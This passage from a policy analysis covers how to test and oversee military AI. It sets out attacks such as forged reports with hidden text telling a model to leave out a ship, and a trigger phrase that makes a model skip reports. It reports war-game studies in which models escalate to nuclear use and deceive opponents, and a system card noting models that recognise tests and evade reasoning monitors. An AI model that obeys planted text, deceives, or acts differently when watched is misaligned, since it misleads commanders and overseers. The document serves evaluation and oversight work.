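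Finally, testers attack the system. Live-fire testing of a tank means shooting at it. The manual's equivalents for AI are "data poisoning, interrogation, evasion, and extraction", meaning corrupting its data, questioning it for information, deceiving it and pulling information out of it. To attack the port summary, testers could forge a report with hidden text that tells the model to leave out a particular ship. The guidebook recommends that attackers adjust each attempt based on the last, since that can expose failures "lurking between the design points of a traditional test plan". DefenseScoop (2025) reported that a Pentagon exercise on language models in military medicine uncovered hundreds of possible vulnerabilities, including demographic bias, though officials shared few details.

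Testers should also simulate data problems that no enemy caused, by withholding half the reports, garbling the scanned pages or delivering everything an hour late.

A system can pass all of these tests and still be wrong for the mission. Verification checks whether the system meets its specification, and validation checks whether the specification fits the mission. For example, the port summary might mention every suspicious ship in the harbour when the commander needed to know which expected ship had not arrived.

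### How many clean trials are enough

The limit of 1 in 1,000 for missed weapons ships has a price, which a short calculation reveals. Let *p* be the true chance that a summary contains a serious failure, and assume that the summaries are independent, so that one result tells nothing about the next. The chance that *n* summaries in a row are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The testers want the highest failure rate that would still leave a 5% chance of such a run:

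- (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05
- *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
- *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small

Under the statistical rule of three, the 95% upper bound on a model's failure rate is about 3/*n* after *n* trials with no failures. If the true rate were any higher, a run that long without a failure would happen less than one time in 20. This is why 300 planted requests can show that a classifier misses fewer than 1%, if it catches all of them.

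| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Grading time at ten minutes each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 500 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 5,000 hours |

Ten graders working six hours a day would finish 3,000 summaries in under nine working days, but 30,000 would take them about four months. Software can grade faster, but then people have to check its grading.

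A good system can also fail such a test by bad luck. One with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, ten times better than the requirement, still has about a 26% chance of at least one failure in 3,000 trials. A longer test that allows one failure reduces this risk. No more than one failure in about 4,750 trials supports the same claim of 1 in 1,000, and the better system would pass about 92% of the time. The testers have to choose the rule before they start, because a team that can extend the test whenever it dislikes the result can get almost any result it wants.

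According to the guidebook, the errors of machine-learning systems often do not follow a predictable statistical distribution. The rule of three can still be used, because it works for any pattern of errors as long as the trials are independent and drawn at random from the same mix of work that the system will handle in use. Both conditions are hard to satisfy in military work.

Independence often fails inside the test itself. A team short of real reports may produce 3,000 batches by writing thirty versions of each of 100 originals. If versions of the same original tend to succeed or fail together, the test contains much less information than its size suggests. A standard correction from survey statistics is

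*effective trials* = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

where *m* is the number of versions of each original and *ρ* measures how alike their results are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With thirty versions and a *ρ* of only 0.2, the 3,000 trials are worth about 440, and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to about 0.7%. If *ρ* is 1, they are worth 100, and the bound is 3%.

Conditions also change after the test ends. Suppose a war breaks out and 5% of the batches are of a kind the testers never saw, such as hurried reports from a port that has just changed hands. If the model fails on a tenth of those, they alone produce a failure rate of 0.5%, five times the limit, and no number of peacetime trials would have revealed the problem.

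An adversary undermines the calculation most, because it doesn't choose inputs at random. Suppose a certain phrase makes the model skip any report containing it, and the phrase turns up by chance in one batch in a million. A random test of 30,000 batches would have about a 97% chance of missing it. But an enemy who discovers the phrase can put it in every report it controls about the ships it wants to hide, and the model will then miss nearly all of those reports. This is why the guidebook recommends that testers characterise average and worst-case performance separately.

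For the worst case, the contract could specify how much attack effort the system must withstand instead of an error rate. For example, it might require that five skilled attackers who know the system spend 200 hours on it without finding a way to hide a ship. That result would be useful evidence, but nobody can convert it into a probability, and a more skilled attacker might still succeed.

### Models in simulated crises

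Some missions have far fewer than 3,000 past cases with known right answers. Nuclear crises have been few, and historians still argue about what the right decisions were. Researchers have instead put models into invented crises and watched what they chose.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, started much of this debate. It tested five models, now long out of date, by having copies of each govern eight fictional countries over a simulated two weeks. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

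Kenneth Payne, a scholar of strategy at King's College London, ran a more demanding version in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers, two at a time. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted what its opponent would do, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Over 21 games and 329 turns, the models produced about 780,000 words of reasoning.

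At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95%), though full strategic attacks were rare. No model ever chose to give way, even under acute pressure, and at most a model reduced the level of violence. The models also deceived one another by announcing actions they did not plan to take. The effect of deadlines may be the most useful finding for testers, because testing GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would have made it look cautious. It was restrained in those games and won none of them, but when the game had a fixed end it escalated sharply and won three-quarters.

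Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues tested single decisions instead of whole games. In the *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* (2025), they gave seven models 400 expert-written scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. The models often recommended less interventionist actions for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. Three of them, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, gave significantly more escalatory recommendations than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. A headquarters that switches suppliers may therefore get different advice even though no one decided to change policy.

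Experiments like these can refute general claims. One game in which a model uses a nuclear weapon to gain an advantage disproves the claim that it never would. But such experiments are poor at predicting how often a model would give dangerous advice in a real headquarters. Payne's models played heads of state with sole authority, a job that nobody proposes to give them, and a model that writes options for a staff officer has a different task and different instructions. The list of available actions, the scoring and the wording of the scenario all affect the result. The 21 games are also far from 21 independent trials, because they were all played among the same three models.

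Testers also need a human baseline to interpret a high rate of escalation, since people escalate in war games too. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared 214 national security experts with language models in the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts, but they could be more aggressive and were strongly affected by changes to the scenario. For a planning tool, testers could make the same comparison using the command's own officers, instructions and deadlines.

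### When the model recognises the test

A crisis between two invented countries is very easy to recognise as a test, and recent models seem to be getting better at recognising tests. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which reports the model's safety tests, recorded more signs that the model detected it was being evaluated. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

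If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, 3,000 trials without a failure bound its failure rate only in situations that look like tests. There is little obvious reason why a model would summarise shipping reports worse in real use than in a test. The risk is greater for conduct that its training penalised, such as taking a forbidden shortcut, because the model may have learned to behave well when a situation looks like a test.

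To find out how recognisable their material is, testers could mix 500 test batches with 500 real ones, remove the labels and ask the model to sort them. If it does much better than chance, something gives the tests away, perhaps invented ship names or reports that are too tidy, and the testers can rewrite the batches and try again. A model might conceal its ability to tell them apart, so a low score is weaker evidence than a high one. As a further check, testers could secretly plant batches in the live service and compare the error rate with the laboratory rate, which it should match.

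### Thirty days from release to the field

All of this takes time, and the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy prioritizes speed. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes its line "Speed wins". *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a memo from the law firm Holland & Knight, gives the details. The Pentagon wants to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and will make this a primary criterion in future purchases. The strategy lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate. It also creates a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. In a speech reported by Air University, Hegseth said that the Pentagon now treats such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

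The serious argument for this is that delay also harms people, because it leaves them with an older model that may make more mistakes. Suppose the old model misses 2% of weapons ships and the new one 1%. An office that handles 1,000 such ships a month would miss 60 more of them during a six-month test than if it had switched immediately. Real use also exposes faults that laboratory tests don't, and rivals may field new models without waiting. Even the guidebook, which was written under the previous approach, recommends continuous testing over a single examination at the end.

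But the calculation about the 60 ships assumes that the new model is better at this task, which is what the test is supposed to establish. A model can beat its predecessor on every public benchmark and still omit the thirtieth report in an Arabic batch. Each new version also resets the count of clean trials to zero, at least for any behaviour that may have changed, so monthly releases could leave a command permanently relying on a model that nobody has finished testing.

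Critics worry most about who will do the checking. The legal commentary *Governance as a "Blocker"* argues that the strategy turns oversight from a baseline into "a negotiable exception" while retirements, buyouts and job cuts reduce the staff who would have to judge each exception. An "any lawful use" clause also shifts responsibility for managing risk to the government. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told DefenseScoop in 2025 that the Pentagon had halved the office of its director of operational testing, and that proper assessments take far longer than the schedule of the four prototype awards allowed. When DefenseScoop asked how the Pentagon had vetted the award winners' models, an official replied that it would assess risks during prototyping and declined to elaborate.

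Congress could close some of the gap, because the board cannot waive a statute. But Gledhill warned in *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe* that Congress's 2025 defence bill would roll back tests of whether a contractor's promises are technically feasible.

The June memorandum is hard to reconcile with the January strategy. It requires both "rigorous" testing and rapid adoption of the newest models, without ranking them. A Pentagon board presumably can't set aside an order from the President. It might still be able to waive the Pentagon's own rules for carrying out that order, but the public documents don't settle whether it can.

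Thirty days is enough for a good deal of testing if the work starts before the release. With the test data and answer key already in place, ten graders could grade about 7,500 summaries in the 21 working days. If they found no failures and the summaries were independent, the results would support a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 2,500, but not fewer than 1 in 10,000. Access before release would give testers more time, and under the 2025 prototype agreements companies already brief officials on their upcoming models.

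A new model could then go to different users at different times. People who draft routine letters might have it on the day it arrives. The port analysts would get it after their 3,000 trials, and the office that compiles target lists would keep the old version until the new one had passed a longer test and withstood a test attack. If the board waived any of these tests, the waiver should name the test, the person who accepts the risk, and the evidence that replaces the test. It should also expire on a fixed date, by which the testers would have to finish the work or the command would have to return to the old model.

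## When human approval counts as human judgement

When critics worry about a model's mistakes, officials usually reply that a person makes the final decision. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes an unnamed Pentagon official as saying that Pentagon policy ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official cited Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomous weapons. But the directive contains no such requirement, and it may not apply to software that proposes targets to people.

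### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The latest public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classifies weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It still counts as autonomous if an operator is watching and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected. It may find possible targets, point them out to the operator, time the shot and steer itself to the target, as long as the operator decides what to attack.

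An operator may select a whole group, such as one particular formation of tanks. If the operator instead sends a drone to attack any tank of a certain model, the drone is autonomous, because it picks the individual tanks.

The directive prohibits neither kind. Designers must build both so that the people in charge can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, in *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, objects that neither this version nor the 2012 original makes clear what level is appropriate. Arguably the level should be left open, since the crew of a ship under missile attack cannot deliberate like the planners of a strike next month. But if two officials watched an officer approve forty vehicles in ninety seconds, they could not use the text to settle a disagreement about whether that was appropriate.

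The requirement also mainly concerns how a weapon is designed, so a weapon with a clear screen and a cancel button allows judgement even if a tired operator never uses either. Other provisions require training and "appropriate care", but none sets a minimum time or specifies what evidence an operator must see.

Autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The officials check, among other things, that the weapon will stay within the intended area and time, that its tests are realistic and that lawyers have reviewed it. A substantial change to its algorithms, mission or targets requires a new review. The directive exempts:

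- semi-autonomous weapons
- weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they select only objects, such as incoming missiles, as targets
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against objects
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". Congress has since passed a provision on such waivers, titled "Notification of waivers" in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. According to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), officials repeatedly declined to say publicly which weapons had gone through the review.

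CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the directive's 2023 revision that the phrase "human in the loop" appeared nowhere in Pentagon policy, and the revision did not add it. The official may have been describing military practice, but a commander can change a practice without amending the directive.

### Software that proposes targets

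The directive covers weapon systems and excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and "systems that are not weapon systems". Maven is software that officers use to find and rank targets, and it does not fire weapons. Suppose it proposes a warehouse near the port, an officer approves, and a missile flies to the coordinates. The missile needs no senior review, because the officer's approval counts as an operator selecting the target. Maven did most of the selection, but it is not obviously a weapon, so the directive may not cover it.

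A lawyer could argue the opposite. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapon systems that use autonomy for "cuing potential targets to operators", which fairly describes part of what Maven does. If Maven and the missile together form one weapon system, the directive's rules on testing and human judgement apply to both. They would still not need the senior review, because an operator approves each target.

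Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research group, want the Pentagon to treat such software as a weapon in its own right. *Defining Autonomy* argues that officials read the directive as a rule about drones and munitions, although the directive's definition depends on what a system does. The proposed definition covers any agent, in a munition or in software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A program in a data centre that commands a swarm of drones would then need the senior review. This would close a gap that a promise of cloud-only deployment leaves open.

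But as long as a person has to approve each target, Maven arguably falls outside that definition too, however little of the selecting that person does. The same problem affects OpenAI's promise that its models will not "independently direct" weapons.

### The overdue update

The President's June memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. No new version appears to have become public by early December. The Pentagon may have finished one without releasing it, so outsiders cannot tell whether or how the directive has changed.

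Jack Shanahan, who founded Project Maven, says in Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* that three months was enough to make modest changes to the directive but not to overhaul it. A late update could mean a bigger rewrite or just an ordinary delay. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* says that Hegseth's January AI memo "apparently" removed the human judgement requirement. That seems unlikely, because the Pentagon was still citing the directive as its policy months later.

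Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon is building a new command to use uncrewed weapons, due to begin operating by 1 October 2027.

Some members of Congress have noticed the gap for software that proposes targets. In a June letter described in DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), Senator Ruben Gallego asked how the revised policy would guard against harm from such software's recommendations. The Senate's draft defence bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment". That would extend the phrase to planning software, but NOTUS points out that the bill doesn't specify what that judgement would involve. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*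 described the bill's path through Congress as uncertain.

### How people use a machine's advice

Experiments can partly answer whether an approval involves any judgement, and psychologists have studied the question for decades. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave students a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that was usually right, and others had only the instruments. Students with the aid missed about 41% of the events it failed to report, compared with 3% for students without it. When the aid made a wrong recommendation, students followed it about 65% of the time, although their instruments contradicted it and were always correct.

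Holbrook and colleagues (2024) studied drone-strike decisions in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants looked at ambiguous images, decided whether each showed an enemy or a civilian, and chose whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decision in more than half the cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, which is no better than chance.

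In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI slightly distrusted it, and people with a little experience relied on it too much. This over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. A one-day course on AI might therefore move some reviewers from trusting it too little to trusting it too much.

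Few of these participants were officers, and nobody would die if they were wrong. The evidence on whether professionals are more careful is not encouraging. Mosier and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, tested 25 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots missed more than half of the automation's failures and shut down a healthy engine in response to a false fire warning.

In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both airmen. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the jet as an incoming missile, that the crew had about a minute to decide, and that their training had encouraged them to trust the system.

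These results make it unsafe to assume that training eliminates automation bias. The 41% and 65% figures are a reason to run the experiment on targeting officers, but they don't show how often those officers would approve a wrong proposal from Maven, since the tasks, the software and the stakes all differ.

### A thousand targets in a day

Newsweek reported in November 2026, in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war on Iran, which began on 28 February. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Critics often treat the number as proof that nobody could have checked the targets properly, but that depends on how many people were checking and when they started:

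*time per target* = *reviewers* × *hours each works* ÷ *targets*

| Staffing for 1,000 targets | Time per target |
| --- | --- |
| One reviewer for all 24 hours | 86 seconds |
| 20 reviewers on duty throughout the 24 hours | about 29 minutes |
| 20 reviewers working eight hours a day for the previous 30 days | 4.8 hours |

The last row matters because planners can choose buildings and runways long before a war starts. The time available per target ranges from 86 seconds to nearly five hours, so the strike rate proves little without staffing figures, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published any. If a single officer had to sign for every target during that day, the officer had at most 86 seconds per target, however many analysts had prepared the files.

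The average review time can also mislead. Twenty reviewers on duty for 24 hours have 480 hours between them. If they spend ten minutes on each of 900 isolated military sites, they have 330 hours left for the other 100, or more than three hours each. That is probably better than spending 29 minutes on each of the 1,000, provided someone knows which 100 are difficult.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, explosives destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southeastern Iran, while parents were on their way to pick up their children. AP (2026) reconstructed the attack from satellite images, video and interviews. The school stood inside the walls of a Revolutionary Guard compound. The building had once been part of the base but was fenced off and converted into a school more than a decade earlier. Airwars, a London group that tracks conflicts, has identified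 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, all aged 13 or younger. Iranian officials put the total at more than 175, according to Stewart and Zengerle (2026) of Reuters.

Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November. A letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026) refers to reports that investigators submitted their work in April. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the findings until after the elections on 3 November. After a strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility in less than a month.

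A United Nations mission found grounds to believe that the Minab strike was American and a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). But President Trump said in June, "I don't think it was us."

Everything else about the cause comes from press reports, mostly citing unnamed officials, and from people with a stake in the answer. Daily Sabah's *US probe finds American forces behind strike on Iranian elementary school* summarises a preliminary military finding that officers took the coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency data, which still listed the school as part of the base. An official told AP that an analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the strike, but the people who developed the targets never learned of it.

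Others blame staff cuts. Hegseth shrank the Pentagon's civilian protection office, and Wes Bryant, who used to work there, told AP that the cuts stopped its work updating the lists of sites that forces must not strike. But Bryant also said people at the Pentagon already knew the lists were out of date when he worked there, so the cuts cannot be the whole explanation.

AI's role in the strike on an Iranian school is the least settled part of the case. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from officials involved in the unreleased review. The headline blames only AI, but the article lists over-reliance on AI alongside flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts. EconoTimes adds that, according to Bloomberg, Maven recommended the school site as a target.

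Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). His ignorance is plausible, since Anthropic had no access to the prompts. David Petraeus, a retired general, has also said he believes a human made the final call, but this is his opinion, not an official finding.

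Most of these accounts could be true together. If the database listed a barracks, Maven could have passed that on as Palantir built it to, and the people using Maven could still have relied on it too heavily. A person could have made the final decision and checked it against the same database, but that check would have agreed with the software whether it took 86 seconds or 29 minutes. Whatever part AI played, Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions.

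### Measuring a reviewer's judgement

A human check is useful only if the reviewer can find errors that the software missed. To find out how long this takes, testers could give targeting staff old files with known errors and allow two, ten or thirty minutes for each. The minimum review time for each kind of target should be roughly the point after which staff stop finding more errors. Software can enforce this minimum by rejecting earlier approvals. Some reviewers will leave the file open without reading it until the time is up, so the log should also record which documents they looked at.

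Each file needs at least one piece of evidence that doesn't come from the model or the data it used. For a building, this could be a recent image together with a search of other agencies' records. A second record counts as independent if it would reveal an error in the first. The analyst's old identification of the school would have passed this test, if anyone had found it. A language model might be very useful for finding such records, because it can search thousands of reports for evidence against a target as easily as for evidence in favour.

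Reviewers should record their own view before they see the software's recommendation. They may still change their minds, as participants in Holbrook's experiment did after deciding first, but there will be a record of every change. Reviewers also need the authority to reject a target without asking permission. A commander who overrules them should have to give a written reason, and nobody should rate reviewers by the number of targets they approve. Their training should include many cases in which the software is wrong, because people who have only seen it succeed have little reason to look for failures.

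The log of rejections is useful when compared with the software's measured error rate. Suppose tests show that 2% of its proposals are wrong, or about 20 in 1,000. If reviewers reject only one of those 1,000, they have caught at most one of the 20 errors. If they reject 50, they may have caught all 20, or they may have rejected 50 valid targets and missed every error. A very low rejection rate can therefore show that reviewers are approving proposals without properly checking them, but a high rate doesn't prove that they are using good judgement.

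To distinguish good rejections from bad ones, testers have to plant errors. They might mix 60 false targets, such as a clinic labelled as a command post, into several hundred genuine files. If the reviewers catch 45, their detection rate is 75%, and the true rate probably lies between about 63% and 84%. The expected number of wrong targets that get through is then

*targets* × *error rate* × (1 − *detection rate*)

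With 1,000 targets and a 2% error rate, 20 targets would be wrong, and reviewers who catch 75% of them would miss about five. If they catch only 25% when working at wartime speed, they would miss 15. Testers should run the exercise at that speed and also count how many genuine targets the reviewers reject. They should use a training copy of the system, because approving a planted clinic on a live system could lead to a real strike.

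A commander can then set an acceptable detection rate for each kind of target before an operation, and sign for it. This would give the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" a numerical standard, which it now lacks.

### When delay costs lives

Rules like these slow an attack down, and people sometimes die because of the delay. CSIS argues that human operators won't be able to keep up with the amount of data and the pace of future wars, and that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture". If a drone spots a mobile missile launcher that will move in ten minutes, the launcher will be gone before a thirty-minute review ends, and its missile may then hit a barracks or a city.

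The limits should therefore depend on the target. A reviewer can't spend half an hour on an incoming missile, and the directive already exempts supervised defences against such attacks from senior review. For the launcher, a commander could approve the type of target, the area and the hours in advance, so the reviewer would only have to confirm what the vehicle is and whether civilians are near it. Two minutes might be enough for that, but the exercise with planted errors would have to confirm it.

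Buildings are different because they don't move, so reviewers can examine them months ahead and make only a brief check for changes on the day. The school in Minab had been a school for more than ten years, so reviewers could have identified it as one before the war began.

A command that must review 1,000 new targets in one day can add people instead of cutting the time spent on each target. If two independent reviewers each spend thirty minutes on every target, the reviews take 1,000 hours. That requires 125 people working eight-hour shifts, with about 42 on duty at any time. For comparison, CSIS notes that when Iran shot down an American jet in April, the military used 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel to rescue its crew of two. If a command cannot find 125 reviewers, it can strike fewer targets that day, or its commander can accept a lower detection rate in writing.

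## Surveillance, personal data and classified information

An American whose records an agency has searched may never find out. Few such people can complain or sue, so their protection depends heavily on whether officials follow the rules without outside scrutiny. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon cites several of these rules by name. Most of them predate language models, and they regulate how officials collect, search, keep and share records.

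### What the law requires, and when

The Fourth Amendment to the Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and in criminal cases officers usually need a judge's warrant. The Supreme Court held in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) that police carry out a search when they obtain even two hours of a phone's location history from a company.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) governs electronic surveillance for intelligence purposes. A special court must normally find probable cause that each target is a foreign power or its agent (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal*, 2026). Section 702 let agencies target foreigners abroad without individual orders, and they also collected messages from Americans who wrote to those foreigners. The section lapsed on 12 June 2026. According to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before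 New Congress* (Sledge, 2026), collection can continue under existing court orders until 17 March 2027, and senior Democrats on the intelligence committees want to renew Section 702 before then.

Executive Order 12333, first issued in 1981, covers intelligence work more broadly. Each agency applies it through procedures that the Attorney General approves. *The Collection Fallacy* (Feldman, 2026) sets out the Pentagon's procedures. The order protects "United States persons", who include permanent residents as well as citizens.

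Agencies can also buy data that phone apps and other services gather. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the intelligence agencies, sets the rules for this. Its *Intelligence Community Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* (2024) applies its strictest rules to purchased data that reveals sensitive facts about Americans or contains a lot of identifying information about them.

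| Rule | Collecting | Searching | Keeping | Sharing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fourth Amendment | Usually a warrant to demand phone location records; unsettled for bought ones | The FISA court checks Section 702 search procedures against it | No fixed limit | No fixed limit |
| FISA | A court order for each target, or yearly approval of a Section 702 programme | Court-approved procedures for Section 702 data | Procedures that limit what agencies keep about Americans | Some sharing forbidden |
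| Order 12333, as the Pentagon applies it | Rules start when an office receives the information | Relevant to the mission, narrow, and justified in writing | Five years for information nobody has evaluated | Only to trained people who need it |
| ODNI's rules on sensitive bought data | Approval by the agency's head or a senior delegate | Safeguards the agency picks from a list | Periodic review | Safeguards from the same list |

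No column covers joining one set of records to another, which a language model with access to all the sets does well.

### A profile from three lawful files

Suppose a defence intelligence office is interested in a foreign ship and lawfully holds three sets of data. The first is location records bought from a data seller, which identify phones by advertising ID instead of the owner's name. The second is public posts, in which a shipping broker in Houston mentions a conference, a restaurant and a daughter's football match. The third is the intercepted messages of the ship's officers, some of them to the broker.

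An analyst asks a model who in Houston is helping the ship. The model finds the broker's name in the messages, takes dates and places from the posts, and identifies the only phone that was at each place on the matching date. It then uses that phone's history to write a page on the broker's home, working hours, church, lawyer and weekly visits to a clinic.

Very few location points are enough to single out a person. Suppose the bought data covers 5 million phones, and one phone in 1,000 is near any given place at a given hour. One sighting leaves 5,000 candidates, a second leaves 5, and a third would match a stranger by chance only about once in 200 tries. Real movements are less independent than this assumes, since neighbours share commutes and school runs. In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues tested the idea on fifteen months of records from 1.5 million mobile-phone users. The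 records gave only the hour and the nearest antenna, yet four random points singled out 95% of the users, and two singled out more than half. The Google records in the Supreme Court case were much finer, with a phone's location logged about 720 times a day to within around 20 metres, so four points are about half a percent of one day's record.

A unique match can still be wrong. If the broker's own phone is missing from the purchased data, the best match may be the phone of the broker's spouse, who went to the same restaurant and the same football match. The profile would then attribute the spouse's clinic visits to the broker, with no sign of the error.

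### The same profile under each rule

Whether the Fourth Amendment covers the purchase is an open question. Criminal Legal News' *Surveillance for Sale* (2026) points out that *Chatrie* and the 2018 case it built on, *Carpenter*, both concerned records that the government had compelled a company to hand over. Before *Chatrie*, the Defense Intelligence Agency took the view that *Carpenter* did not require a warrant for bought data, according to a memo quoted in Stare Into The Lights My Pretties' *Intelligence Analysts Use US Smartphone Location Data Without Warrants, Memo Says*. Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, argue that it makes little sense for the answer to depend on whether the government paid. Their argument is stronger, because the Court was concerned with how much the records reveal, and paying for them doesn't change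 that. But they expect litigation to take years, partly because secrecy makes particular purchases hard to find and challenge. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* describes the ruling as only a modest extension of *Carpenter*. Even a ruling that buying the records is a search would leave open whether combining them with other data a year later is a separate search.

The FISA rules concern the intercepted messages. A Senate bill, S. 3893, would require a warrant before officials search Section 702 data for an American, and Mondaq's *Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities* reports that it would also restrict purchases from data sellers. But the analyst asked about a ship and never typed the broker's name. If the model found the name and then searched the messages for it, that looks like a search for an American, even though software chose the term.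 If the model only read every message about the ship, it may not have made such a search. Whether a warrant rule tied to search terms applies could therefore depend on how an engineer designed the retrieval software.

Under interim guidance on AI models from the Intelligence Community (2024), the eighteen agencies and offices that do American intelligence work, a prompt is presumed to "collect" information if it returns something the agency doesn't already hold and somebody saves or uses it. A prompt that returns only what the agency has already collected is not new collection, unless there is a specific reason in that case to treat it as new. No file in the office states that the broker visits a clinic every week, but every fact behind that conclusion was in a file, so on the most natural reading the profile is not new collection. The Pentagon's search rules still require a written justification,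 and "identify who is helping this ship" probably satisfies them.

ODNI's framework comes closest to regulating the join. One of its listed safeguards requires a senior official to approve "queries, searches, or correlations" meant to return information about known Americans. But agencies have to adopt only one or more safeguards suited to the risk, and the list also includes "additional protective measures or training", so an agency could choose training instead of requiring approval. The strict part of the framework also leaves out the broker's posts, since nobody bought them. The framework applies only to intelligence agencies, so it doesn't bind a base's security office.

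Every step may therefore be lawful, even though the result is a record of where one American worships and sees a doctor. Nobody set out to monitor the broker, so even OpenAI's ban on "intentionally" using its models for domestic surveillance might not apply.

There is a decent case for leaving this alone. Joining facts is most of an analyst's job, the broker may really be arranging an arms shipment, and the limits on keeping and sharing information about Americans still apply to the profile once it exists. But those limits rest on the assumption that profiles take a lot of work to build. A human analyst who needed two weeks for each one would build few, and would seldom start with somebody who was only mentioned in passing.

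According to Reason, a libertarian magazine, the Defense Intelligence Agency hired a small AI company in 2019 to map fentanyl distribution from open sources, in a project called SABLE SPEAR. The company's systems reportedly found 400 percent more people engaged in illicit activity than conventional methods had. Without an error rate, the figure doesn't show whether the software was very good or accused many innocent people, but either way more Americans would have files on them.

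### Models that absorb the data

In the example, the office's software fetches records and gives them to the model without changing its weights. An agency can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on the agency's own documents. Feldman cites Defense Llama, which is already in use on classified networks. Scale AI made it by training Meta's Llama model on military doctrine, the law of war and intelligence guides.

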